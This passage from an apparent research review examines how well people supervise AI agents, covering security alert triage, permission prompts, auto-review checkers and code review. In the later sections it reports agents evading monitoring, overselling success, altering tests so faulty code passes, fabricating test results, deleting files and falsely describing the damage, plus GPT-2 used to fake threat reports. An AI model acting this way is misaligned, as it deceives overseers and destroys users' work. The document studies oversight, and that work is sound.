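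Researchers did eliminate the effect by asking which item looked most like a target instead of whether a target was present. However, this question produces a false alarm on every display without a target. When other researchers added a second question asking whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect returned. A supervisor could ask a reviewer to pick the riskiest of an agent's last 20 commands, which might at least make them read all 20, but they would still have to decide whether to stop it.

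Some popular recommendations have not been tested in experiments with agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises organisations to limit each reviewer's workload and to reserve some decisions for people so that they stay engaged and keep their skills. Turan's simulation supports a workload limit, but only because it assumes that reviewers tire. Nobody appears to have compared reviewers who do some of the work themselves with reviewers who only approve what agents do. Rotating reviewers between tasks is also untested. It might relieve fatigue, but it could also move people off a project just as they have learned enough to notice problems.

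## Studies of security analysts who work with AI

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for break-ins. Detection software raises an alert when activity matches a suspicious pattern, such as a burst of failed logins. In alert triage, analysts examine each alert and decide whether to close it or pass it on for deeper investigation. An AI agent can now do much of the searching and propose a verdict, which the analyst checks. The threat here is an outside attacker, not a dangerous command from the agent.

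*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports that large security operations centres handle tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which only a negligible fraction are confirmed break-ins. Passing on a harmless alert wastes someone's time, but closing a real one by mistake can be much worse because nobody may ever look at it again.

### Why most alerts are false

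Suppose a network produces 100,000 events, of which 100 belong to an attack. A detector flags 99% of the attack events and only 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 99 real alerts and 999 false ones, so 91% of its alerts are false. In general, the chance that an alert is real is

$$\Pr(\text{attack} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{Hp}{Hp + F(1 - p)}$$

where $H$ is the detection rate, $F$ the false-alarm rate and $p$ the base rate. For even half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.1%.

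Now suppose an analyst checks every alert, recognises 90% of the real ones and wrongly passes on 5% of the false ones. The analyst then passes on 89 real alerts and 50 false ones, so nearly two thirds are real. That is a great improvement, but the analyst has dismissed ten attack events that the detector caught. An analyst who sees only flagged events also can't recover the one the detector missed.

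*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) uses a similar model, in which the analyst is also 90% accurate. As the share of alerts the analyst reviews rises from 12% to 100%, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the detection rate also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%. The model had no human participants, and its result depends on the system acting on every alert the analyst doesn't review. If a centre ignored unreviewed alerts instead, an analyst who reviewed 12% of all alerts would catch only about 11% of attacks, and reviewing more would increase detection. AI could therefore improve detection in an overloaded centre just by getting more alerts read.

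### Agents working alone

Tsegai and colleagues built the ALERT-BENCH benchmark to test how well agents triage alerts without a person. They replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a multi-stage attack, through working alert software and selected 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of them from the attack. The agent received one alert at a time, searched the surrounding records and decided whether to close or escalate the alert. The main tests used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025.

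The researchers compared five common ways of organising an agent's work. All five missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%. The simplest, in which the agent made a few searches and gave a verdict, performed best.

Agents often treated an empty search as a sign of safety. In one approach, the agent chose each search based on the previous result. It closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. But an empty result may only mean that the agent looked in the wrong place. Asking agents to review their own verdicts introduced more mistakes than it corrected. One approach corrected 16 mistakes and introduced 79, and another corrected 25 and introduced 132.

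Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA to address these weaknesses. One agent gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third decides, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. Using the same model, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. Analysts would have had 230 alerts to read instead of 1,247.

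However, 220 of the attack alerts came from just two detection rules, both about web server errors, and neither rule produced any harmless alerts in the sample. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. A busy website can produce such errors without being attacked, so no real centre could rely on this filter. The other approaches still investigated badly, but AIDA's low error rate may not hold where attacks look more like ordinary activity. AIDA did catch 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second scenario from the same family of recordings.

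AIDA's extra reviewers, a challenger and a judge, also had much the same effect as the analyst in the calculation. In a test on 300 alerts, they reduced false alarms from five to one, but the full system caught 50 of 54 attacks, the same number as the first agent alone.

Another agent, tested in *SIR-Bench* (2026), detected 97.1% of real attacks and rejected 73.4% of false alarms. By the paper's rough figures, experienced analysts under time pressure detect 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. The comparison is loose because the analysts did not work on the same cases. If it is about right, though, a hurried analyst who rechecks the agent's findings could dismiss some real attacks that the agent caught.

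### Trials of analysts with and without AI

Three controlled trials have compared analysts with and without AI help, and the product's maker was involved in each. Microsoft ran two. In 2023, Edelman and colleagues tested its Security Copilot assistant with 149 novices. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) classifies that trial as an unblinded vendor evaluation. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails users have reported as phishing (attempts to trick them into giving up passwords or money).

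The third trial, the Cloud Security Alliance's *A Benchmark Study of AI Agents in the SOC* (2025), tested a product from Dropzone AI in simulated investigations. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the 148 participants were randomly assigned to work with or without the product. Dropzone is a corporate member of the Alliance and supported the project, but did not influence the findings.

| Trial | Speed | Accuracy |
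|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues (Microsoft) | 25.9% faster | 7% higher |
| Bono (Microsoft) | Up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails found per minute | 77% higher |
| Cloud Security Alliance, cloud storage scenario (supported by Dropzone) | 45–61% faster across the two scenarios | 97% with AI, 68% without |
| Cloud Security Alliance, user account scenario (supported by Dropzone) | As above | 85% with AI, 63% without |

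Bono's figure of 6.5 combines speed with detection. Part of the gain came from the agent moving suspicious emails to the front of the queue. Suppose 10 of 100 emails are malicious and each takes a minute to read. In random order, an analyst finds about one malicious email every ten minutes. If the agent puts all ten first, the analyst finds them in ten minutes without getting any better at recognising them. An analyst who reads all 100 catches the same number either way. Sorting the queue therefore improves detection only if the analyst would otherwise run out of time, which is realistic in many centres.

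The 77% improvement in verdict accuracy can't come from sorting alone. If it is a relative increase in the share of correct verdicts, the analysts without the agent were right at most 56% of the time, which suggests that the emails were hard to judge. Bono also found that analysts did not tend to rubber-stamp the agent's verdicts that emails were malicious. That is reassuring about false alarms, but an attack gets through when the agent calls a malicious email harmless and the analyst agrees.

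The Dropzone trial measured whether participants correctly decided that a case needed further action. The gains of 29 and 22 percentage points with AI are large, and Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* reports that participants with AI also completed more of the required steps. But two scenarios cannot represent the range of alerts that a centre receives. Because each scenario had only one right answer, the trial also can't show how participants would balance missed attacks against false alarms.

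The trials provide stronger evidence that AI makes analysts faster than that it helps them detect more attacks. Analysts with AI also reached more correct verdicts, but when most alerts are harmless, an analyst can become more accurate by correctly closing more harmless alerts without catching more attacks. The trials also don't establish that analysts with AI did better than the AI would have alone. That would require testing the AI alone on the same cases, and there appears to be no published trial of alert triage that compares analysts alone, analysts with AI, and AI alone.

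### An agent inside a working centre

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studied real alerts instead of simulated ones. Two doctoral students worked as analysts in a university's security centre for about 14 months and built an agent, the Companion, to take over the routine searching. It looked up suspicious addresses, traced which device and person were involved, and drafted a report. It could read records but not change anything. The US National Science Foundation and Office of Naval Research funded the work.

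During the last months of the study, six other analysts used the Companion on 108 tickets, the centre's records of individual alerts. They reused at least some of its text in 91% of their final reports, but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. Accepting the agent's research was evidently a separate decision from accepting its conclusion. The paper's counts imply the following breakdown:

| Companion's verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst left uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
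|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts made 34 verdicts less alarming and only two more alarming. They never overturned any of the 38 benign verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been right, but no independent expert rechecked them, so it is unknown how many attacks the analysts and the Companion missed. Analysts did correct the Companion's excessive caution, often with local knowledge. Fifteen of the 26 uncertain alerts that they closed as benign involved the same kind of tunnel, a private connection through an outside service. The Companion flagged each one as unusual, but the analysts knew that students on a university network routinely set up such tunnels.

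Analysts rarely closed this sort of communication gap by messaging the agent, sending a follow-up on only 17 of the 108 tickets. On 12 tickets they filled in missing details about a device, user or message themselves. Some rewrote the Companion's standing instructions to suit how they worked, and a typical report then kept 98% of the draft, compared with 70% under the original instructions. The comparison wasn't randomised, and a draft that matches an analyst's habits is not necessarily more accurate.

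Screenshots seem to have made the biggest difference to whether analysts used the Companion. At first it described its search results, and analysts did not want to rely on descriptions that the model might have invented. They used it on only three tickets in the first four weeks. The researchers then added screenshots of the original pages, which the text-only model couldn't fabricate, and in the last four weeks analysts used it on nearly half of the centre's tickets. Analysts can confirm a result from a screenshot without repeating the search, but they can't tell from it whether the agent skipped a search it should have made. Skipped searches were a common reason for missed attacks in ALERT-BENCH.

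The analysts did catch the one outright fabrication the researchers recorded. The Companion named a suspicious web domain that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, and an analyst asked where it came from. These were experienced analysts using an experimental tool at their own risk, and Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that people might be less careful with an officially approved one.

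The researchers estimate that the Companion saved its three heaviest users 30–50% of their time per ticket, but they based this on the analysts' own estimates of how long tickets took before. One analyst typically closed a ticket in 7.6 minutes, compared with an estimated 15 by hand. Another took 20.6 minutes, longer than the analyst's own estimate for a routine ticket and about the same as for a complex one. Analysts also chose which tickets to give the Companion, so they may have picked those it handled well.

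An earlier comparison by Kramer and colleagues, described by Banstola and colleagues, examined how well AI explains incidents, using 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained errors. When analysts and the model wrote them together, the work could take less effort and the summaries could be more readable and consistent. This is some of the more direct evidence that a person can repair a communication gap in security work, but it is not evidence of better detection, because somebody had already found the incidents.

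### The fear of missed attacks

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers and managers, between January 2025 and April 2026. The interviewees rated over-reliance highest among five risks of using language models in their work, above invented facts and leaks of private data. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Security staff have traditionally complained about false alarms, but these practitioners worried more that a model would dismiss a real attack and nobody would notice.

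One manager described how that might happen. The tool works well, so someone skips a review because it is easier, and then another, until the model is making decisions that nobody knowingly delegated to it. A few participants admitted they did not always check a model's output. They blamed time pressure, fatigue, growing familiarity, explanations that sound convincing even when wrong, and a weaker sense of responsibility when a machine is involved in the decision. Some also argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, which is a problem if, as others believed, the tools are most useful to beginners.

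These are perceptions, not measurements of how often analysts miss attacks. The researchers also introduced over-reliance as one of the five risks, which may have made it seem more important. Still, the worry is consistent with the Companion's results, in which analysts readily challenged alarming verdicts but let every benign one stand.

A majority thought that models should lean towards raising false alarms and leave the final check to people. Whether this is wise depends on how many attacks the system already misses. The detector in the earlier example missed only one of 100 attack events, so doubling its false-alarm rate from 1% to 2% would add 999 false alerts and catch at most one more attack event. The potential gain is much larger for an agent that misses 40% of attack alerts. In both cases, the extra alerts would add to the workload of analysts, whose fatigue was already part of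 the problem.

One analyst suggested skipping prior approval where a mistake is easy to undo. If the system wrongly locks someone's account, an administrator can unlock it the next day, while waiting for a person to approve the lock could give an attacker more time. Another analyst considered automated responses too risky. The argument for skipping approval is stronger for locking one account than for disconnecting a critical server, which could halt a business.

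### Fabricated threat reports

Analysts also depend on threat intelligence, published reports about attackers and the weaknesses they exploit. An attacker could plant false reports to mislead analysts and the AI systems that read them. Ranade, Piplai and colleagues tested whether experts would notice such fakes in *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, on security texts. They then gave it the first sentence of real reports and had it write the rest. One fake described a Chinese state espionage group as Russian.

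Ten security professionals with an average of 15 years' experience each judged 28 real texts and 28 fakes. Together they accepted as real 220 of the 280 fakes (79%) and 206 of the 280 real texts (74%), which gives a sensitivity $d'$ of about −0.2, no better than guessing. The paper reports their accuracy as 36.8%, but its counts give 47.5%.

The participants could not look anything up, so the test measured whether experts can recognise a fake by reading it, not whether they would be fooled at work. A quick search would have exposed the mistake about the espionage group. On the other hand, half of the texts were fake and participants knew to look for fakes. Fakes are presumably rarer in daily work, and people tend to miss rare targets more often. Current models also write far more convincingly than GPT-2.

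An agent that cites its sources would not remove this danger, because a screenshot can be real even when the planted report it shows is false. The analyst would have to check the report against an independent source. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies of AI for investigations based on public information and found that most work concerned collecting and analysing material, with much less on verifying it.

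## Records of how people supervise agents in daily use

AI companies log what their customers approve, refuse and interrupt, and code-hosting sites keep public records of reviews. These records cover people working on their own projects, often for months, so they avoid a major weakness of the experiments, whose participants had little at stake. But nobody has marked which of the recorded actions were dangerous, so the records can show how often people step in but usually not what share of the real problems they catch.

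### Prompts that users no longer see

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts covers only prompts that users see, and many users have told the software to stop asking. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt; 5% allow every shell command, and another 43% allow anything that runs through a general-purpose language such as Python. The effect is much the same, since a Python script can delete files or send them to an outside server. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

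Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, and 600 of them run under rules that let the agent act without asking the user. If the user sees the other 400 and approves 388, the approval rate is 97%, but the user has considered only 40% of the actions. The approval rate would not include a dangerous command that ran under a rule.

These rules should mostly remove routine prompts, so the remaining ones should be riskier and users ought to refuse them more often. Yet the approval rate in an earlier Anthropic post was lower, at 93%. Users may have become less careful, Claude may have proposed fewer bad commands, or Anthropic may have counted differently.

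OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizable minority of internal Codex users let it run any command beginning with "python". Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit files and run commands without affecting the rest of the computer, and needs approval only to act outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 would have needed a person's approval. An automated checker approved 713 of these and rejected seven. After the rejections, Codex found another way to proceed in four cases and asked the user in three.

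The checker also approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that users had approved themselves, which shows that it seldom blocks actions users would allow. This doesn't show that the checker is safe, because users may have approved some dangerous actions that it should have stopped. OpenAI therefore measured safety on invented cases, where the checker stopped 90.3% of actions that went too far.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also uses a checker. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the checker blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once. The 7% is not directly comparable to OpenAI's three interruptions in 10,000 actions, because it is a share of chats rather than actions. At OpenAI's rate, a session of 200 actions would have about a 6% chance of at least one interruption.

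### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode, which uses its own checker, in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm scored 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual sessions had the higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

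Serious harm evidently gets past manual approval on real projects, as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests. The comparison between the two modes is much weaker evidence that the checker prevents more harm than manual approval does, because the percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 60 of which contained serious harm, and the pipeline flagged all 60. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, 6% of them would contain serious harm. If it flagged 2,500 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because they were longer and contained more that could trigger a flag, the figure would be 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe.

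Longer sessions could also bias the comparison against auto mode, because an agent that takes more actions has more chances to do harm. Auto mode's advantage per action could therefore be larger than the percentages show.

Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional at the time. Anthropic had advised against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems. Users who followed that advice would have kept manual approval for work on live databases, where an agent can do the most damage. Manual sessions could therefore involve more serious harm even if people were better than the checker at preventing it.

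Some of the harmful actions in manual sessions may never have produced a prompt, because a user's rule had already allowed them. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules, so part of its advantage could come from checking commands that nobody was checking before. That would be a benefit, but it would not show that the checker has better judgement than a person who reads the prompt.

The analysis included only accounts that had agreed to share their data, and the grading model had to infer from the record what each user wanted. A fairer test would assign users to a mode at random and count serious harm in all their sessions, not just the flagged ones.

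### More freedom and more interruptions

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they more often let it run without manual approval, but they also interrupt it more often, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.

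Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, perhaps because they have learned when they need to intervene.

The same numbers could also mean that people become less careful. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, found that each user prompt sets off about ten actions on average. An experienced user who turned off approvals would therefore let about 1,000 actions run in 100 turns and, at the average interruption rate, interrupt nine times.

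Nine interruptions may be enough if they happen on the turns that go wrong, but an interruption rate, like an approval rate, does not show whether they do. The published averages also combine sessions with and without manual approval, so the extra interruptions may not come from the sessions with the fewest other checks.

Claude itself sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by why people had interrupted it. In 32%, people supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% because the user had changed the requirements. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons, although some of the corrections may have stopped one. Interruptions are therefore better evidence that people repair misunderstandings than that they detect threats.

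Other differences between new and experienced users could explain part of the pattern. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. It also notes that manual approval was the default, so some people were changing a setting they had never chosen. The study covered only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published it in February would have had to average about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

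Fewer interventions can also mean that the agent has improved. Among Anthropic staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. That success rate is not an independent measure, because Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, but it is still a reason not to treat every drop in intervention as neglect.

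Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes mislabelled actions as having human involvement. Only 0.8% of actions, such as emailing a customer, appeared to be irreversible. If that estimate is about right, asking for approval only before irreversible actions would produce about eight prompts per 1,000 actions. A reviewer could read that many properly, but the software would have to recognise which actions could not be undone.

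### Questions and corrections

Benchmarks suggest that agents ask too few questions. In the February study, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) or ask for approval (11%). Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

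*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in an independent set of almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public software projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 4.5%. The two studies may have counted questions differently, and developers who publish their logs are not typical users, so it is unclear which study is closer to everyday use.

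Users in these sessions corrected the agent far more often than they interrupted it. After about 46% of turns, the user's next message corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. This is the best sign in the usage records that people notice and respond to communication gaps. It also shows how much users have to find misunderstandings themselves when the agent rarely asks questions. However, a model classified the messages, and the percentage does not show how often a correction solved the problem.

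Frequent corrections did not protect users from security weaknesses in the finished code. Users pushed back about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when they shared the writing, yet an automated scanner found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines in the agent-written sessions and 0.15 in the shared ones. The projects may have differed, and scanners raise false alarms. But users presumably corrected the mistakes they could see, and a security weakness often has no visible effect until someone exploits it.

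Baumann and colleagues also cite a later analysis of their data by the research organisation Transluce, which found that agents seriously evaded monitoring in 1.9% of sessions and oversold their success in 1.8%. These estimates suggest a base rate. If they are right, agents will make their results sound better than they are in about two of every 100 sessions a person supervises, which is rare enough that the findings on rare targets are a concern.

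People seem to focus on what the agent should do and let it decide how. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, users made about 70% of planning decisions but only 20% of execution decisions. This is consistent with users rejecting 39% of plans but only 3% of individual actions. Supervising the plan is a sensible way to close communication gaps about the goal, but users can miss mistakes in individual commands.

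The same study suggests that knowing the subject helps people recover when a session goes wrong. Of the sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of experts' and 4% of novices' ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of troubled sessions, and everyone else in 5–7%. The comparison is partly circular, because Claude rated users' expertise from the same transcripts, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked it to verify and whether they corrected it. Users who steered a session well were thus more likely to be rated as experts.

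### Reviewers who approve more over time

Many programmers never watch an agent work and see only its pull request, a proposed code change that someone reviews before it takes effect. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in public projects during the first seven months of 2025. They sorted each person's reviews by date, 11,429 in all, and compared the earliest tenth with the latest tenth.

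| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

In the remaining reviews, reviewers commented without approving the change or formally requesting another. Individual reviewers varied a lot around the average, with 52% approving more in the second half of their reviews than in the first, 28% approving less and 20% not changing.

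This pattern would appear if reviewers had become used to agents' code and stopped reading it closely, but also if the code had improved and reviewers were still careful. Suppose reviewers approve 90% of good changes and 5% of bad ones. If 27% of the changes are good, they will approve about 28% overall. The approval rate would rise to about 42% if the share of good changes rose to 44% and reviewers stayed just as careful. It would also rise that far if the code didn't improve but reviewers began approving 25% of bad changes, which would let through five times as many bad changes as before.

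Yu and colleagues made several checks, but the results of most fit both explanations. The typical size of a pull request stayed the same, so reviewers were not just seeing smaller changes, but size is a poor measure of quality. In the same projects, approval of agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of human-written code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Reviewers had therefore not become more lenient about all code, but the same pattern would appear if agents' code had improved and people's had not.

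Among reviewers who had worked with more than one agent, approval of Codex, Copilot and Devin rose by about nine percentage points each. This suggests that one product's improvement did not cause the whole rise. However, all the main agents received updates in 2025, and reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give them.

The most useful check compared how well the date of a review and the reviewer's number of earlier reviews predicted approval. The date should matter if better code explained the rise in approval, and the number of earlier reviews should matter if habituation did. The number of earlier reviews predicted approval, and the date contributed little. But each reviewer's later reviews also have later dates, so it is hard to separate the two effects within one person's record.

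Yu and colleagues rely mainly on the comments. Reviewers whose approval rates rose the most also tended to cut back most on commenting, which the researchers interpret as declining effort. But better code would also give careful reviewers less to comment on, and approving a change takes fewer comments than objecting to it. The median time between a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this is also inconclusive, because most of that time may have passed before anyone looked at the request.

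A follow-up on the same reviews, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), gives some evidence against carelessness. It examined 10,104 comments and again found rising approval. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the comments had not become shorter, more repetitive or less specific, and reviewers were about as likely as before to suggest a concrete improvement. This pattern would fit reviewers who read every change but find less wrong, as well as reviewers who read only some of the changes closely.

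The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality, so the records cannot settle the question. Independent experts could settle it by grading a random sample of early and late pull requests without knowing their dates or whether they were approved. If reviewers had approved a growing share of the changes the experts graded as bad, habituation would be the better explanation.

Other records of code review are mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for code written by people. This suggests that many reviewers engage with agents' work, although the extra rounds could also mean that the code needed more repair. The paper also cites evidence that many agent-written pull requests receive no review. A study of reviewers' decisions leaves out these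 pull requests, so it could show careful reviewing in a project where most of the agent's code is merged unread.

The volume of code is another problem. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line. This ratio can fall even when reviewers write more comments. If a project triples its output and its reviewers write twice as many comments, the number of comments per line falls by a third.

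Bodkin and colleagues also argue that the usage figures AI companies publish do not show whether staff understand the work they approve. A programmer may intervene because they spotted a flaw in the code or because a test failed. The researchers propose that independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it without AI help, and that development on it stop if they can't. They have not yet tested whether such audits would help people catch more problems.

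### Short runs in deployed systems

Most of these records come from coding, where people can test an agent's work and usually undo it. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents for a wider range of uses, including banking and health care, and interviewed 20 teams. They based their main results on 86 systems in regular or pilot use.

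Respondents could skip questions, so the best-known figures come from fewer than 86 systems. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question about steps, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Of the 31 who described how they evaluated results, 74% used human checking, 52% used a model as a judge, and many used both. With only 31 answers, the true share using human checking could plausibly be from 57% to 86%, even if the respondents were typical. They may not have been typical, since the researchers recruited them largely through conferences, an online course and professional networks.

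According to the interviews, teams supervised their agents closely because many tasks have no quick automatic test of success. For instance, a mistake by an AI agent handling insurance may become apparent only when a claim fails or a patient's approval is delayed. Teams had experts check the agents' output and often limited what the agents could do. One agent that investigated software failures could write reports for engineers but could not change the live system.

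Some teams had a model rate its confidence in each answer. They sent the low-confidence answers to experts and had people check a random sample of the rest. These checks will not catch most of the model's confident mistakes, but they let the team estimate how common those mistakes are.

The survey describes how developers try to keep agents under control but doesn't measure how well their reviewers perform. For example, a person who intervenes after every five steps might read all five or none. The teams also said they prioritized the quality of results over security and relied largely on restrictions such as read-only access to prevent harm. Their systems may have been safe mainly because the agents could do little damage, whether or not anyone checked closely.

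Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, and people have since begun giving agents much longer tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by May 2026, 25.6% of sampled individual Codex users had made at least one request that would take a person an estimated eight hours or more.

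## Interviews with supervisors and reports of incidents

Usage records show when supervisors step in, but not what they were thinking when they approved an action or left an agent alone, which interviewers can ask about. Incident reports can show what went wrong when supervision failed and, occasionally, why it succeeded.

### How developers say they supervise agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used agents for work at least weekly, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. The researchers asked the developers what they did before, during and after an agent's run, then grouped the answers into themes. Twelve developers worked at the researchers' company, Microsoft, partly because developers elsewhere were reluctant to discuss confidential work.

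Developers did much of their supervision before the agent started. Some kept a file of standing instructions or listed things the agent must never delete, while others kept the default settings. Many also drafted a plan with the agent and split the job into small pieces that they could test separately. One had learned not to leave an agent unsupervised on a large project, because it would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one elsewhere.

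Developers plan this way to try to close communication gaps in advance, but they found it hard to know how much to spell out. One gave the example of describing to an agent a trip from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent might write code for exactly that trip, when the program needed a general setting for how long a stop lasts.

Developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. They relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent partway through a task often failed, so one developer would stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that developers could get by without watching agents because they gave them small tasks. Developers who now hand over a day's work at a time can't assume they can do the same.

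The developers talked most about checking finished work. How closely they checked depended on what the code was for. One approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on this developer knowing exactly how it worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Close reading was slow because the developers had not written the code, and they had to reread it after each correction in case the agent had changed something else.

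### Four rules of thumb

To reduce the reading, developers used four rules of thumb:

- If the plan was good, the agent's work probably is too. One developer looked only at the plan and the result, and did not care what the agent did in between.
- If the code passes its tests, it is correct.
- A quick look at the output or the agent's summary will reveal any problems.
- It is reasonable to trust the agent on unfamiliar ground. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line, and the lines "looked legit".

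The researchers at first disagreed about whether these rules were risky shortcuts or ways of coping, and concluded that they were imperfect but necessary. Nobody independently checked the developers' code, so the study can't show how many faults get past the rules. It also can't show how common each rule is, because it had only 17 participants. They were heavy users at well-resourced companies, and Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced people to find supervision harder.

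In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or having flaws that could let them do so. In some, the agent deleted files that the user had asked it to archive or rename. In 28 reports, the agent lost the user's instructions when its software condensed a long session to save space. An agent could presumably lose an agreed plan the same way.

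Other agents changed tests so that faulty code would pass, and one made up its test results. A developer who ran the tests would catch the made-up results but might miss the altered tests. Skimming the agent's summary can also miss problems, since one agent reported no problems right after erasing a file.

One interviewed developer gave two agents the same request when the work was unfamiliar, and trusted the answer more if the agents agreed. Like a second human reviewer, a second agent helps little if it makes the same mistakes as the first, and models trained on similar code may well do so.

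### What the file reports show

The 290 reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and 205 of them come from GitHub issue pages. Of the 290, 158 describe actual harm, 49 demonstrate that an attack would work, and 83 describe weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. Zhong and colleagues labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels. The table covers the cases of harm and the demonstrated attacks, except for reports that lacked the relevant information.

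| Question | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do afterwards? | Carried on as if nothing had happened: 68%; recognised the harm and apologised: 21%; gave a false account: 11% |
| When did the user notice? | Immediately: 83%; later: 10%; never: 8% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily: 31%; with substantial effort: 29%; only partly: 17%; not at all: 23% |

The second row probably overstates how often users notice damage, because people cannot report damage they have not noticed. The cases that users never noticed came from security researchers.

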